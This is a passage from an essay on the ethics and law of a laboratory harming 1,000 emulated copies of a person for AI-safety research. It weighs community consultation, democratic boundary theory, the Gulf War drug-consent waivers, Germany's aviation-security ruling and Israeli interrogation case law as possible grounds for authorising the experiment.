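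People who went to the meetings were more favourable, though they too were more willing to approve the trial than to join it. Longfield, Morris and colleagues (2008), in *Community meetings for emergency research community consultation*, surveyed 150 people at three meetings in the San Antonio area. Of those who replied, 82 percent approved the trial for their community, 35 percent objected to research without prior consent, and fewer than 67 percent would have taken part or enrolled family members. People who attend such meetings may differ from those who become trauma patients. Researchers preparing a later trauma trial instead polled five communities by calling random telephone numbers.

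The company controlled some of what people could learn about the trial. In a 2008 review, Apte reports that ethics boards had to sign non-disclosure forms before they could read the protocol, and that the company did not show it at community meetings. When the lead investigator learned that a member of one board had doubts about the hospital phase, the company withdrew its application before that board met. A second board returned the application with similar concerns, and the company looked for other cities instead of replying. Because neither board had formally refused, neither had to write the report that would have warned other boards.

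### Why the consultation counted for anything

Even a well-informed community cannot consent for a stranger. But the people at the San Antonio meetings had a standing that outsiders lacked, because any of them might have been in a crash the following week. They would then have faced the same risk as everyone else they were voting to expose, and might have gained from the treatment. This gave them a reason to be careful. The hospital phase weakened this link between approving the risk and sharing in the possible gains, because those gains went to soldiers abroad. Critics also thought that this phase required personal consent.

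In the test request, by contrast, no human voter can become one of the 1,000 copies. Voters would gain if the experiment lowered the risk of a catastrophe, but none of them would spend a month in distress for it. The laboratory could choose the person to scan by lottery among the voters, which might make them think harder, but the copies would still suffer in that person's place.

The rest of the rule doesn't fit the request either. The laboratory could ask a copy for its consent, and it knows who the subjects will be. The edits offer the subjects no benefit, and the community they come from consists of one volunteer.

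### Who is entitled to a say

A laboratory could appeal to democracy instead of the medical model. Whether that works depends on who belongs to the electorate, a question political theorists call the boundary problem.

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that choosing voters by who is actually affected is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. He concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which means giving nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* (2020) still lists it as an open question whether interests must be actually, probably or possibly affected. *Democracy and the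 All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but objects that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

Under the principle, everyone in the world would vote on the test request, because an AI catastrophe could affect anyone. The copies would also have a vote, but the laboratory has not started them yet. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, so leaving them out does not violate the principle. A common argument for this is that our choices determine which people will exist, so those people would not have been better off had we chosen differently. A laboratory might make the same argument about starting a copy, but it could not do so about editing one, because that copy already exists and would have been better off without the edits.

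The rival view gives people a say because they are subject to power, rather than because they have interests at stake. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, used it to argue that a state may not close its borders on its own authority. Replying to a critic in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, Abizadeh (2010) argued that a border regime must come from a political process in which those subject to it, including foreigners, have a right to take part. On this view, a Mexican whom American border guards turn back should have a say in American law because she is subject to it. Somebody in Norway who merely loses business because of the same border policy might have a say if having interests at stake were enough, but not on this view.

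On this view, the copies have a stronger claim to a say than any foreigner at a border. The laboratory controls their surroundings, their memories and whether they continue to exist. The state backs that control, because the police would treat anyone who freed a copy as a thief. The public's claim is weaker because voters would benefit from the experiment without being subjected to anyone's power, so a majority vote could not replace the copies' agreement.

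*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* defends a narrower test, under which a state owes democratic justification only to people subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. The test would exclude many would-be immigrants, who can go on living elsewhere, but it is less likely to exclude a copy that cannot leave. The laboratory might answer that the experiment lasts only a month, but if it erases the copies afterwards, they will have spent their whole lives since waking in the experiment.

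The remaining option is to let others speak for the copies, as relatives and community representatives do for patients under the emergency rule. Edmund Burke, an eighteenth-century politician and writer, called a similar arrangement virtual representation. He thought someone could represent people who had not elected him if he shared their interests and feelings, but that this could not last long unless it rested on some real connection. An unedited copy from the same scan might qualify, at least until the other copies were edited. The general public would not, because its interest in the experiment conflicts with theirs.

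### Counting copies

Suppose 150 townspeople vote on the test request and split as the San Antonio survey did, 123 for and 27 against. The result depends on how the town counts the 1,000 copies and on which person the laboratory scanned.

| Rule | All copies oppose the experiment | All copies support it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies have no vote | Passes, 123 to 27 | Passes, 123 to 27 |
| Each copy has one vote | Fails, 1,027 to 123 | Passes, 1,123 to 27 |
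| The copies share one vote | Passes, 123 to 28 | Passes, 124 to 27 |

Giving each copy a vote may not protect them, because the laboratory decides how many copies there are and whose brain they come from. If it scans someone enthusiastic about the test, it can win the vote by running more copies of that person. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so even the 1,000 copies in the test request could have reversed that election. Parents also create voters, but children must wait eighteen years to vote, and they develop their own opinions.

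Sharing one vote removes the incentive to start copies to gain votes, but it leaves the copies with almost no influence. The 100 copies in distress are the worst off. If the copies decide their shared vote by majority after the edits, the other 900 can outvote those 100, and the town can then outvote all the copies. In a world vote, the counting method hardly matters, because billions of humans would outnumber the 1,000 copies either way.

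A third method gives people votes in proportion to what they have at stake. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* notes that rights to participate need not be equal if they rest on interests, and the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defended proportional power in 2010. If, as assumed earlier, the experiment would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, humans together would stand to gain the equivalent of 80 million lives. If a month of severe distress counted as much as a death, the 100 copies would have 100 lives at stake and would lose the vote by 80 million to 100. The vote would repeat a utilitarian calculation without adding any authority to it, and it would depend on the same unchecked estimate from the laboratory.

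### Shulman and Bostrom on copyable minds

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the wider problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Digital minds are so easy to copy that they could soon outnumber humans, and their combined claims to resources and influence could exceed everyone else's. They think ignoring those claims could be a moral catastrophe, but naively respecting them could be disastrous for humanity. They recommend reforming norms and institutions, and planning which kinds of digital minds to create.

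*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022) develops the point, arguing that rights such as the freedom to reproduce would need adapting for minds with superhuman capacities to use them, much as campaign finance laws limit the spending of billionaires. Like Bradley and Saad, the paper questions whether informed consent would reliably protect digital minds. It adds that an unusually compliant mind could make enough copies of itself to form a large exploited underclass.

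Applied to elections, their approach suggests limiting either the number of copies or the power of each copy's vote.

- **A cap on copying** would stop anyone from flooding an election. But the humans who set the cap would have an interest in keeping it low, as established voters have often had in keeping others out. A country with a strict cap might also worry that less careful rivals would gain from having more copies.
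- **Splitting a vote** would divide the source person's ballot among the copies whenever somebody started them. Each of the 1,000 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote if the source person had died in the scan, and the 100 in distress would have a tenth of a vote between them. This would make copying useless for winning elections. But the copies become different people as soon as their experiences differ, and the usual case for equal votes is that each person's life matters equally, however that person came to exist.
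- **A waiting period**, like the years before a child can vote, would discourage anyone from starting copies just before an election. It would also exclude every copy in the test request, since none is due to run for more than a month.

These rules might suit a society where copies live for years, hold jobs and pay taxes. They are meant to prevent copies from having too much power over humans. In the test request the copies have almost no power, and a fraction of a vote would not let any of them stop an edit.

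### What people would grant

A 2024 survey gives some evidence of how a public vote on digital minds might go if one were held. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 what people would owe an AI system if they were confident that it had experiences such as pleasure and pain. Respondents agreed more than they disagreed that such a system deserved respect and legal protection. Support was lowest for autonomy, computing rights such as access to energy, and civil and political rights, including the vote. Respondents were much less willing to protect such systems than to protect animals or the environment, and researchers and the public were each divided over whether to protect the systems' welfare for their own sake.

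People might still resist a request to create minds that suffer, though for a different reason. Among the public, 41 percent agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31 percent disagreed. Among researchers, 17 percent agreed and 59 percent disagreed. Some of the public's caution may come from fear, since 59 percent thought such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI. A voter who opposes creating these minds because they are dangerous might accept harming them if the laboratory said that doing so would make everyone safer.

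Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts for forecasts in early 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The experts expected moderate public support for giving digital minds basic protection from harm within a decade of the first one, and limited support for giving them full civil rights. They also expected the public to considerably underestimate how much digital minds can suffer or feel pleasure. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered the subject important.

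Both surveys focused more on AI systems than on emulations. Caviola and Saad told their experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, though the experts thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience at all. An emulation that can talk about its childhood and ask about its sister might win more sympathy than a chatbot, if the laboratory let voters speak to it.

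## The national government: waiving soldiers' consent in the Gulf War

A public vote takes months to organize, so a laboratory that expected a catastrophe sooner might go to the government instead. Governments already claim the power to endanger some people to protect everyone, most clearly when they send soldiers to war. In 1990 the US Defense Department wanted to go further and give soldiers drugs without their consent, for uses the FDA had not approved. The FDA agreed, and Congress later had to decide who should hold that power.

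### Two drugs for Desert Shield

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and American troops began deploying to Saudi Arabia in Operation Desert Shield. Iraq had already used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own Kurdish citizens, so the Defense Department chose two drugs that might protect the troops.

Pyridostigmine bromide is a tablet that doctors prescribe for myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. Military doctors expected that soldiers who took it before a nerve gas attack would respond better to the standard antidotes. Botulinum toxoid is a vaccine against the toxin that causes botulism, and laboratory workers at risk of exposure had used it for over 20 years. Nobody could test either product against the weapon itself without poisoning volunteers, and the evidence that pyridostigmine worked against nerve gas came entirely from animals.

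The law classed both products as investigational, so anyone giving them needed the recipient's informed consent. The law made an exception where the experts giving the drug "deem it not feasible" to obtain consent. Until then, the FDA had applied this exception only to patients in a life-threatening emergency who could not communicate. A separate law, 10 USC 980, barred the department from funding research on people without their consent. The department's lawyers argued that giving the drugs would be treatment, not research, according to GulfLINK's *The History of the Interim Rule*, part of a study by the research organization RAND.

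On 30 October Enrique Mendez, the department's senior health official, asked the FDA for a wider exception. FDA's *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990) prints his letter, in which he argues that "military combat is different". A commander cannot excuse a soldier from the mission for refusing a drug, and Mendez thought it would be indefensible to send that soldier into nerve gas unprotected. A refusal could also endanger the rest of the unit. Mendez proposed that the FDA commissioner decide each request, so that somebody outside the military would check it.

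The FDA issued an interim rule on 21 December that took effect at once. It allowed the commissioner to waive consent under these conditions:

- The request concerned a specific military operation involving combat or an immediate threat of it.
- An ethics board had approved giving the drug without consent.
- No satisfactory alternative was available, and withholding the drug would be contrary to the soldiers' best interests.

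Each waiver expired after a year or when the operation ended, whichever came first, but the department could ask for a renewal. It applied for both waivers a week after the rule appeared, and by 8 January 1991 the commissioner, David Kessler, had granted them. The bombing of Iraq began nine days later. At a later U.S. House hearing, Christopher Shays said that before the Gulf War there had been no sanctioned military exception to informed consent.

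### Doe v. Sullivan

On 11 January a serviceman in Saudi Arabia sued under the name John Doe. Judge Stanley Harris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991), within three weeks. He held that the choice of drugs was a military decision for the elected branches. He added that Doe would have lost anyway, partly because the department was giving the drugs for a military purpose, not a scientific one.

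The war had ended by the time the D.C. Circuit heard *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991) in March, and the government argued that nothing remained to decide. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg disagreed because the rule was still in force, Doe was still a soldier, and a waiver lasting a year at most would usually end before the courts could finish reviewing it. She also held that the courts could review the rule, because Doe was challenging a civilian agency's reading of a statute and not a battlefield order. Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought the case had ended with the war.

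But the court upheld the rule, rejecting all three of Doe's arguments.

- **The drug statute.** Doe argued that obtaining consent is feasible whenever a person can understand the choice and answer. The court found the words ambiguous and deferred to the FDA, which read them to cover situations where asking would be impracticable.
- **The research statute.** Doe argued that 10 USC 980 required consent. The court answered that this law limits the Defense Department and so could not invalidate a rule made by the FDA.
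- **The Constitution.** Due process usually protects a person's freedom to refuse serious medical treatment. But Doe had challenged the whole rule, so he had to show that every possible use of it would be unconstitutional. The court thought its use in the Gulf was constitutional, because the safety of other troops and the success of the mission counterbalanced his interest in refusing.

Doe's lawyer conceded that Doe would lose if the court found the drug statute ambiguous, because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so a court facing a new rule like this one would have to decide for itself what "not feasible" means. Ginsburg also left open the possibility that a later waiver might violate the Constitution. But soldiers might have trouble challenging a waiver in time, because the rule did not require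 the government to publish its requests or waivers, and a soldier might learn of one only when a medic handed him the drug.

### What happened in the Gulf

More than 250,000 troops took pyridostigmine, and about 8,000 received the botulinum vaccine. The pyridostigmine tablets came in packs of 21, to take every eight hours, and unit commanders decided when to start. Army doctors studied one group of 41,650 soldiers, about half of whom reported side effects. Most found them tolerable, but the group made 483 visits to aid stations or clinics.

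The FDA had waived consent for pyridostigmine largely because the Department of Defense promised to tell all the troops about its risks and benefits. The department later acknowledged that the information did not arrive before the fighting began. In one of its surveys, 47 percent of respondents said they had received inadequate information, according to FDA's *Letter from Department of Health and Human Services to Edward D. Martin* (1997). Some soldiers took the wrong amount, and others ignored orders to take it.

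The way the vaccine was given casts doubt on the claim that the department could not have asked for consent. Commanders in the Gulf did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so they let soldiers decline it. As far as officials could later reconstruct, the Pentagon did not learn of this until the fighting was over. Once soldiers could refuse, the reason for the waiver no longer applied, and the department should have obtained their full informed consent. It could not produce signed consent forms, and the FDA concluded that it had not routinely obtained consent.

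FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics* (1999) reports that the first military ethics board to review the vaccine recommended giving it only with consent. A second military board then approved giving it without consent, and it is unclear whether its members knew what the first had concluded.

The department also classified which units had received the vaccine, because the pattern might have revealed its battle plans, and so left the vaccinations out of soldiers' permanent records. After the war many veterans became ill, and researchers could not reliably find out who had taken what. *White House Sets Rules for Use of Investigational Drugs* (1999), an article on a Defense Department news site, reports that a research review could not rule out pyridostigmine as a cause, though defense leaders stood by the decision to issue it.

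President Clinton set up an advisory committee on the illnesses in 1995. It accepted that both agencies had deliberated carefully before the war, but criticized the department's records and the FDA's failure to find a better policy in the five years since. It also held that a government that waives consent has a strong obligation to monitor the health of the people it treated.

The department said it had learned from the Gulf. But after it vaccinated troops in Bosnia against tick-borne encephalitis, this time with their consent, congressional auditors found no record of the vaccination in the permanent files of 141 of the 588 recipients. In July 1997 the FDA wrote that, because of these failures, it had no confidence that the department could meet its obligations when using investigational drugs.

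### The President takes over

In 1996 Public Citizen and two veterans' groups petitioned the FDA to revoke the rule. The FDA asked for comments the following year and received 134, 119 of them in favor of revoking it. Only two were in favor of keeping it as written, and one of those came from the Defense Department.

In October 1998, Congress passed a modified version of an amendment by Senator Robert Byrd, according to GulfLINK. The new provision, 10 USC 1107(f), took the decision away from the FDA, so that consent "may be waived only by the President". The President had to find in writing that obtaining consent was not feasible, was contrary to the soldier's best interests or was not in the interests of national security. The defense secretary then had to notify the leaders of the congressional defense committees of the waiver and the reasons for it.

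On 30 September 1999, President Clinton issued Executive Order 13139, *Improving Health Protection of Military Personnel Participating in Particular Military Operations*. The order allows waivers of consent "only when absolutely necessary" (text at CustomsMobile). Its other requirements include telling troops why the President waived consent and how the Defense Department will track side effects (notes to the U.S. Code, govinfo).

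Five days later the FDA replaced its 1990 rule with stricter criteria. The defense secretary must certify that the troops face a substantial risk of a life-threatening exposure, that no satisfactory alternative exists, and that letting individuals refuse could endanger them, their comrades and the mission. The ethics board must include at least three members from outside the federal government. Every soldier must receive written information about the drug, and the department must be able to trace each dose to the person who took it.

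A dispute over the anthrax vaccine tested the new law. In 1998 the department began ordering troops to take the vaccine, relying on a 1970 FDA licence. Some of them sued, arguing that the licence did not cover inhaled anthrax, the form they would face in an attack. In *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (2003), Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the military needed their consent. In October 2004 he declared compulsory vaccination illegal without consent or a presidential waiver, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*.

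President George W. Bush did not sign a waiver. The department made the vaccine voluntary for a time. In December 2005 the FDA confirmed that the licence covered inhaled anthrax, which allowed compulsory vaccination to resume. The case shows that a court can enforce the rule that only the President may waive soldiers' consent, but also that the government may avoid needing a waiver by having its own agency reclassify the drug.

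### The law as it stands

Congress has since removed two of the three grounds. According to FindLaw, the President may now waive consent only after determining in writing that obtaining it "is not in the interests of national security". This change may not have narrowed the power, because the 1998 statute required the President to apply the FDA's criteria only to the two grounds that Congress later removed. The FDA observed in 1999 that the statute set no criteria for the third. The executive order tells the President to consider the FDA's criteria in national security cases, but any President can revoke an executive order without asking Congress.

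Another law, 10 USC 1107a, covers products that the FDA authorizes for an emergency before fully approving them. People offered such a product are normally told that they may refuse it. Only the President can withhold that option from soldiers, again by finding in writing that offering it is not in the interests of national security. The COVID-19 vaccines were first available under this kind of authorization, and the Pentagon made vaccination compulsory only after the FDA fully approved one in August 2021. No President is known to have used either power.

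Pyridostigmine no longer needs a waiver for its main military use. *New FDA Approvals* (2003) reports that the FDA approved it to protect combat troops against the nerve gas soman, under a rule that allows animal evidence when testing on people would be unethical.

### What a law for copies could borrow

A legislature that wanted to let the government decide on the test request could adapt several parts of this system.

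- **A named decision-maker.** The President has to sign a waiver personally, so voters know whom to blame. Under the test request, responsibility could be spread among the laboratory's managers, funders and advisers.
- **Written criteria.** The FDA's 1999 rule asks how good the evidence is, how serious the threat is and whether there is an alternative. A law for copies should require the same answers from the laboratory and apply its criteria to every ground for a waiver.
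- **Notice to the legislature.** Members of Congress learn of a waiver and the reasons for it even if the details are secret. They could question the laboratory's estimate of the risk, and change the law if they thought the government was abusing it.
- **A time limit.** The 1990 rule ended each waiver after a year at most, and the present statute ties each one to a particular military operation. The danger from AI has no obvious end date, so a law for copies should authorize a single experiment and not everything a laboratory might do about that danger.
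- **Court review.** The courts heard both soldiers' cases, but the first appeal decision came after the war. Review might now be harder, because Doe sued under a law that lets courts set aside the acts of federal agencies, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an agency under it.

The review would have to come before the experiment began, since a court could do little for a copy after its month was over. Someone would also need standing to sue, perhaps a guardian with access to the laboratory's records.

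These protections depend on soldiers' legal right to informed consent, which is why a President needs a waiver. No research law clearly gives copies that right, so a laboratory has nothing to ask the government to waive. A legislature would have to require the copies' consent before it could sensibly decide when to allow exceptions.

### Why copies are not like the soldiers

The drugs in the Gulf were meant to protect the soldiers who took them. Some soldiers may have been harmed, but the FDA insisted that a waiver was ethical only if the drug was in the recipients' best interests. The edits in the test request would hurt the copies for other people's benefit, and the laboratory expects the harm. A government could cite the current statute, which is a closer model for the test request than the Gulf War rule because it requires only a finding about national security and no longer mentions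 the soldier's interests. But the power to waive consent still covers only members of the armed forces and, according to Justia's *2011 US Code* (2011), only drugs that require consent because they are investigational.

The law on military research is a better comparison because the test request is purely research, whereas the Defense Department defended its plan by insisting that it was treating soldiers, not studying them. That law is less favourable to the laboratory. An officer can order a soldier into combat, but not into an experiment that offers him no benefit. 10 USC 980 requires consent for military research, and Congress has allowed the defense secretary to waive it only for developing a medical product that the armed forces need, in a project that may directly benefit the subject.

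The government could cite conscription to support its claim. A state can draft a 19-year-old who never agreed to fight and send him to hold a bridge where he will probably die. If it may do that to protect the country, the argument goes, it may surely require a month of distress from 100 copies to protect the world. One answer is that conscripts come from the community they defend, share in its safety if they survive, and can help vote out the government that drafted them. This answer is incomplete, because the United States drafted men under 21 for Vietnam before most of them could vote. But many Americans thought that was unjust, which helped persuade them to lower the voting age in 1971.

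The state drafts people who already exist, and an enemy creates much of the danger they face, whereas the laboratory would create both the copies and the source of their distress. A closer parallel would be a government that had children in order to send them to the front.

The soldiers could also complain afterwards. Veterans testified before Congress, petitioned the FDA and wrote many of the comments against the 1990 rule, and they helped change the law. If the laboratory erased its copies after a month, nobody who had been through the experiment would be left to testify.

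### AI emergencies in 2026

National governments claimed few new powers over AI emergencies in 2026. In the United States, September's voluntary White House accord does not let President Trump halt or approve projects. The Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that he opposes slowing the industry down. His appointment of Jay Clayton to head the "Super Intelligence Force" does not by itself create legal powers over private laboratories.

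The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It could act against a laboratory that lied to its customers, or perhaps to a source person, but it protects consumers, and copies are not consumers. The United States and China have also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel might help in a crisis that crossed borders, but it does not regulate experiments.

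Other governments have gone further in regulating AI, though mostly to protect the people who use it. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July, and South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) describes companies withdrawing products in response. A copy is certainly human-like, but the test request would not involve offering it to the public as a service. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, which would probably cover the test request. According to the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026, Britain had no bill on the most advanced AI, although a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law a week later.

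Older emergency laws might matter more. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. Parliament must approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30. Ministers could conceivably use the act to shut down a dangerous laboratory, but it would be much harder to read it as permission to harm copies. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to put contracts needed for national defence ahead of other work. A President who believed the laboratory's claims could try to use the act to get the laboratory the computers it needed, but the act contains no procedure for deciding whether the laboratory may make anyone suffer on them.

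## Emergency beyond the law: German and Israeli rulings and theories of the exception

Legislators wrote none of these emergency laws with copies in mind, so a government that wanted the test request to go ahead might claim that the emergency itself gave it the power. Courts in Germany and Israel have ruled on such claims. The German government wanted the power to kill innocent airline passengers to save people on the ground, and the Israeli security service was hurting suspects to find bombs. Both courts refused to let officials approve the harm in advance, but neither said that an official who caused it anyway must go to prison.

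### A hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank's tower unless he could make a phone call to the United States. Police evacuated the city centre while two fighter jets followed him. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands.

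Two years later, with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. The air force first had to try to warn the aircraft, divert it or force it to land. Six frequent flyers challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared section 14(3) void.

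One of the Court's grounds was that the constitution did not allow the military to use its weapons in disaster relief and required the whole cabinet, not one minister, to decide when a disaster affected several German states. In 2012 the Court's two senates jointly relaxed the rule on weapons for catastrophes, but they did not reopen the other ground, human dignity.

The German constitution makes dignity inviolable, and the Court has long read this to mean that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. The Court reasoned that hijackers treat their passengers as objects, and that the state would do the same if it shot the plane down, because the passengers could do nothing to avoid it and would be "killed as a means to save others". It found that dignity would not bar the air force from shooting down a plane that carried only attackers. They had chosen to attack and could turn back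 at any time, so holding them responsible would treat them as people who make choices.

The Court also answered four arguments for shooting. A laboratory could make its own version of each.

| Argument for shooting | The Court's answer | The laboratory's version |
|---|---|---|
| The passengers are about to die anyway | A life has the same protection however little of it is left, and nobody can be sure that the passengers are lost | The copies will exist for only a month |
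| People accept this risk when they board | This is "an entirely preposterous fiction" | The copies remember signing the form |
| The passengers have become part of the weapon | This turns people into things | The copies are part of the laboratory's software |
| The state must protect the people on the ground | It must, but only by constitutional means, and it owes the passengers protection too | The experiment might save millions |

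The hardest argument to answer is that the passengers will die anyway. If a plane will hit a full stadium in four minutes, shooting it down shortens the passengers' lives by four minutes and may save thousands of other people. The Court replied in part that officials would rarely know enough to be sure. A pilots' association had told the judges that interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain uncertain until the end. But the Court would have reached the same conclusion even if officials were certain, because it held that a person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live. Lepsius describes the issue as the ultimate question of whether security concerns may override individual lives, and many people think that in this case they should.

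The argument is much weaker for copies. The hijackers put the passengers in danger, whereas the laboratory itself would decide that the copies' lives end after a month.

Critics of the ruling also object that the air force would not be using the passengers. It would shoot even if the plane carried only the hijackers, so the passengers' deaths would be a side effect. The laboratory cannot make this argument, because its experiment could not happen without the copies. The Court's reasoning therefore fits the test request better than the case it decided.

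It is less clear that a German court would apply the judgment to a copy. The judgment describes the right to life as protecting the "biological and physical existence" of human beings, which a copy does not have. But its account of dignity refers to conscious subjects who are free to shape their own lives, and a faithful copy would be one. The judgment also reaffirms that a person's claim to respect outlasts death, so a court could perhaps protect a dead source person from degrading uses of the scan even if it thought the copies had no rights.

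### What the German ruling left open

The Court ruled only that parliament could not make the killing lawful in advance. It did not decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. In September 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give the order if there were no other way to protect the public, citing an emergency above the law.

Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror* (2015) puts a fictional pilot on trial for acting without such an order. He has shot down an airliner with 164 people on board to save 70,000 in a stadium, and the audience votes on the verdict. When German television broadcast the play in 2016, about 87 percent of voting viewers acquitted him. They may have thought he did right, or only that he did not deserve prison. Either view is compatible with the Court's ruling, since excusing one pilot does not permit others to do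 the same.

The judges also left open whether a person could have a duty to die for the community, as some lawyers had argued, if that were the only way to save the state and its legal order from destruction. The Court did not need to decide this because the law dealt with crimes and accidents outside a state of war, and hijackers do not usually threaten the existence of the state.

An AI catastrophe could end every state, so a government might try to use this opening. But a duty to die for the community is only plausible for its members, who have lived under its protection. The copies would have no such protection, and laws in several American states would deny that they were persons. A government that refuses to recognize them as members can hardly ask them to die for the community.

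### Physical force in Israeli interrogations

In 1987 an official commission concluded that interrogators from Israel's General Security Service (the Shin Bet) could use moderate physical pressure on people suspected of terrorism to obtain information that would save lives. It relied on the necessity defence in Israel's penal code. The service then adopted rules on which officers could approve which methods, and a committee of ministers approved the rules.

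One interrogation method was to shake a suspect's upper body so hard that his head swung back and forth. Another was to tie him to a low, tilted chair for hours, with a sack over his head and loud music playing. One man died after interrogators shook him. The government said that shaking had prevented murderous attacks, and attacks had killed 121 people in Israel in less than two and a half years.

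It argued that if necessity means an interrogator commits no crime, his superiors should be free to tell him beforehand when he may use force. The Supreme Court of Israel's *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999) rejected this. It described the defence as covering "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event", whereas a rulebook covers events that officials expect. The Court accepted that an interrogator who used force to find a bomb might escape punishment, much like the bookkeeper who sends the company's money to stop a plague, but this would not mean that he had the power to use force.

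Only the Knesset, Israel's parliament, could grant that power, and its law would have to respect the country's basic guarantee of dignity and liberty. The Court's president, Aharon Barak, wrote that "a democracy must sometimes fight with one hand tied behind its back," and the judges knew that their ruling might make it harder to stop attacks.

Justice Yaakov Kedmi agreed that the rules were illegal, but he thought the state's duty to defend itself gave it authority to act against a ticking bomb even without a statute. He proposed suspending the judgment for a year, during which interrogators could use exceptional methods in such cases if the attorney general explicitly approved. None of the other eight judges joined him.

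### How approval returned

The 1999 ruling also said that the attorney general could adopt guidelines on when he would not prosecute interrogators who claimed necessity. He did so within two months, and his guidelines encouraged the security service to write its own rules for internal consultation. Interrogators now had no permission to use force, but they had a fairly good idea of when they could use it without being punished.

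The Court considered the results in two later cases. One concerned As'ad Abu Ghosh, whom security forces had arrested in 2007 on suspicion of making explosives for Hamas. *‘Pressure Techniques’ and Oversight of Shin Bet Interrogations* (Chachko 2017) reports that his interrogators consulted their superiors and then used what the Court called pressure techniques. He told them about two explosives laboratories and named a man to whom he had given an explosive vest. Seventeen days after the interrogation, security forces found a vest hidden in Tel Aviv. Abu Ghosh said interrogators had slammed him against walls and forced him into painful positions.

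In *Abu Ghosh v. Attorney General* (2017), the Supreme Court of Israel upheld the decision not to open a criminal investigation into Abu Ghosh's interrogators. The judges accepted that the interrogators had not tortured him, which the necessity defence would not cover, and they set what Lawfare's *Back to the ‘Ticking Bomb’ Doctrine* calls a very high threshold for challenging interrogation methods. They added that the interrogators could have used the same techniques even without being convinced that he knew about that particular explosive vest. Chachko thinks this passage "looks more like an authorization than an excuse".

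The Supreme Court of Israel's *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018) went further. Interrogators suspected that Firas Tbeish, a Hamas member, knew where more than ten weapons were hidden and was concealing a planned attack. They used "special means" on him on two days in September 2012, and he told them about weapons he had stored and passed on. Nobody knew when an attack might take place, and Justice Isaac Amit conceded that this was not a classic ticking bomb. The Court held that it was enough for the interrogation to be immediately necessary, even if the danger was some way off.

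Tbeish also challenged the service's secret rules for consultation, which the judges read before ruling. The government argued that senior officers "cannot authorize" an interrogator to use force but "can state their opinion" that the situation calls for it. The Court accepted this and distinguished advice given in real time about one suspect from general instructions given in advance, which remain unlawful. It thought experienced officers would restrain interrogators, and noted that the officers themselves could be prosecuted for an unreasonable decision.

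Advance approval thus returned, one case at a time. An interrogator can ask before he uses force, an experienced superior can tell him that the conditions seem to apply, and he knows that prosecutors will take this into account. The superior's opinion may not legally be an authorization, but the interrogator would find it hard to tell the difference. Chachko (2018) reports in *Tabish v. Attorney General and the Legal Framework Governing Physical Coercion* that hundreds of complaints had led to only one criminal investigation.

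The 1999 ruling still made a difference. Justice Amit wrote that the service had used these methods much less often after it. The Court's defence of consultation also has some force, because an interrogator who must decide alone may well be more dangerous than one who can consult others. Chachko suggests that if Israel accepts that physical methods are sometimes excusable, it might do better to drop the pretence and adopt strict, clear rules.

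A laboratory could follow the same path. A researcher might hurt a copy in an unplanned emergency, and a prosecutor might reasonably decide not to charge her. The laboratory would then want guidance on similar cases and a number to call for advice. After a few years, the copies would have lost most of their protection without anyone voting to remove it.

The necessity defence also applies only to acts that are crimes. Interrogators need it because assault is illegal, but probably no current law makes it a crime to cause a copy distress. A legislature would have to create that offence before the defence could apply.

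### Schmitt and Agamben

Both courts assumed that law still applied in an emergency, but the German jurist Carl Schmitt did not. He began *Political Theology* (1922) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception". He used "exception" to mean a danger so extreme that the state suspends its ordinary law to survive. Lawmakers cannot list every such danger in advance or specify what it would take to meet it, so somebody has to decide when the normal rules stop applying. For Schmitt, that person holds the highest power in the state, whatever the constitution provides.

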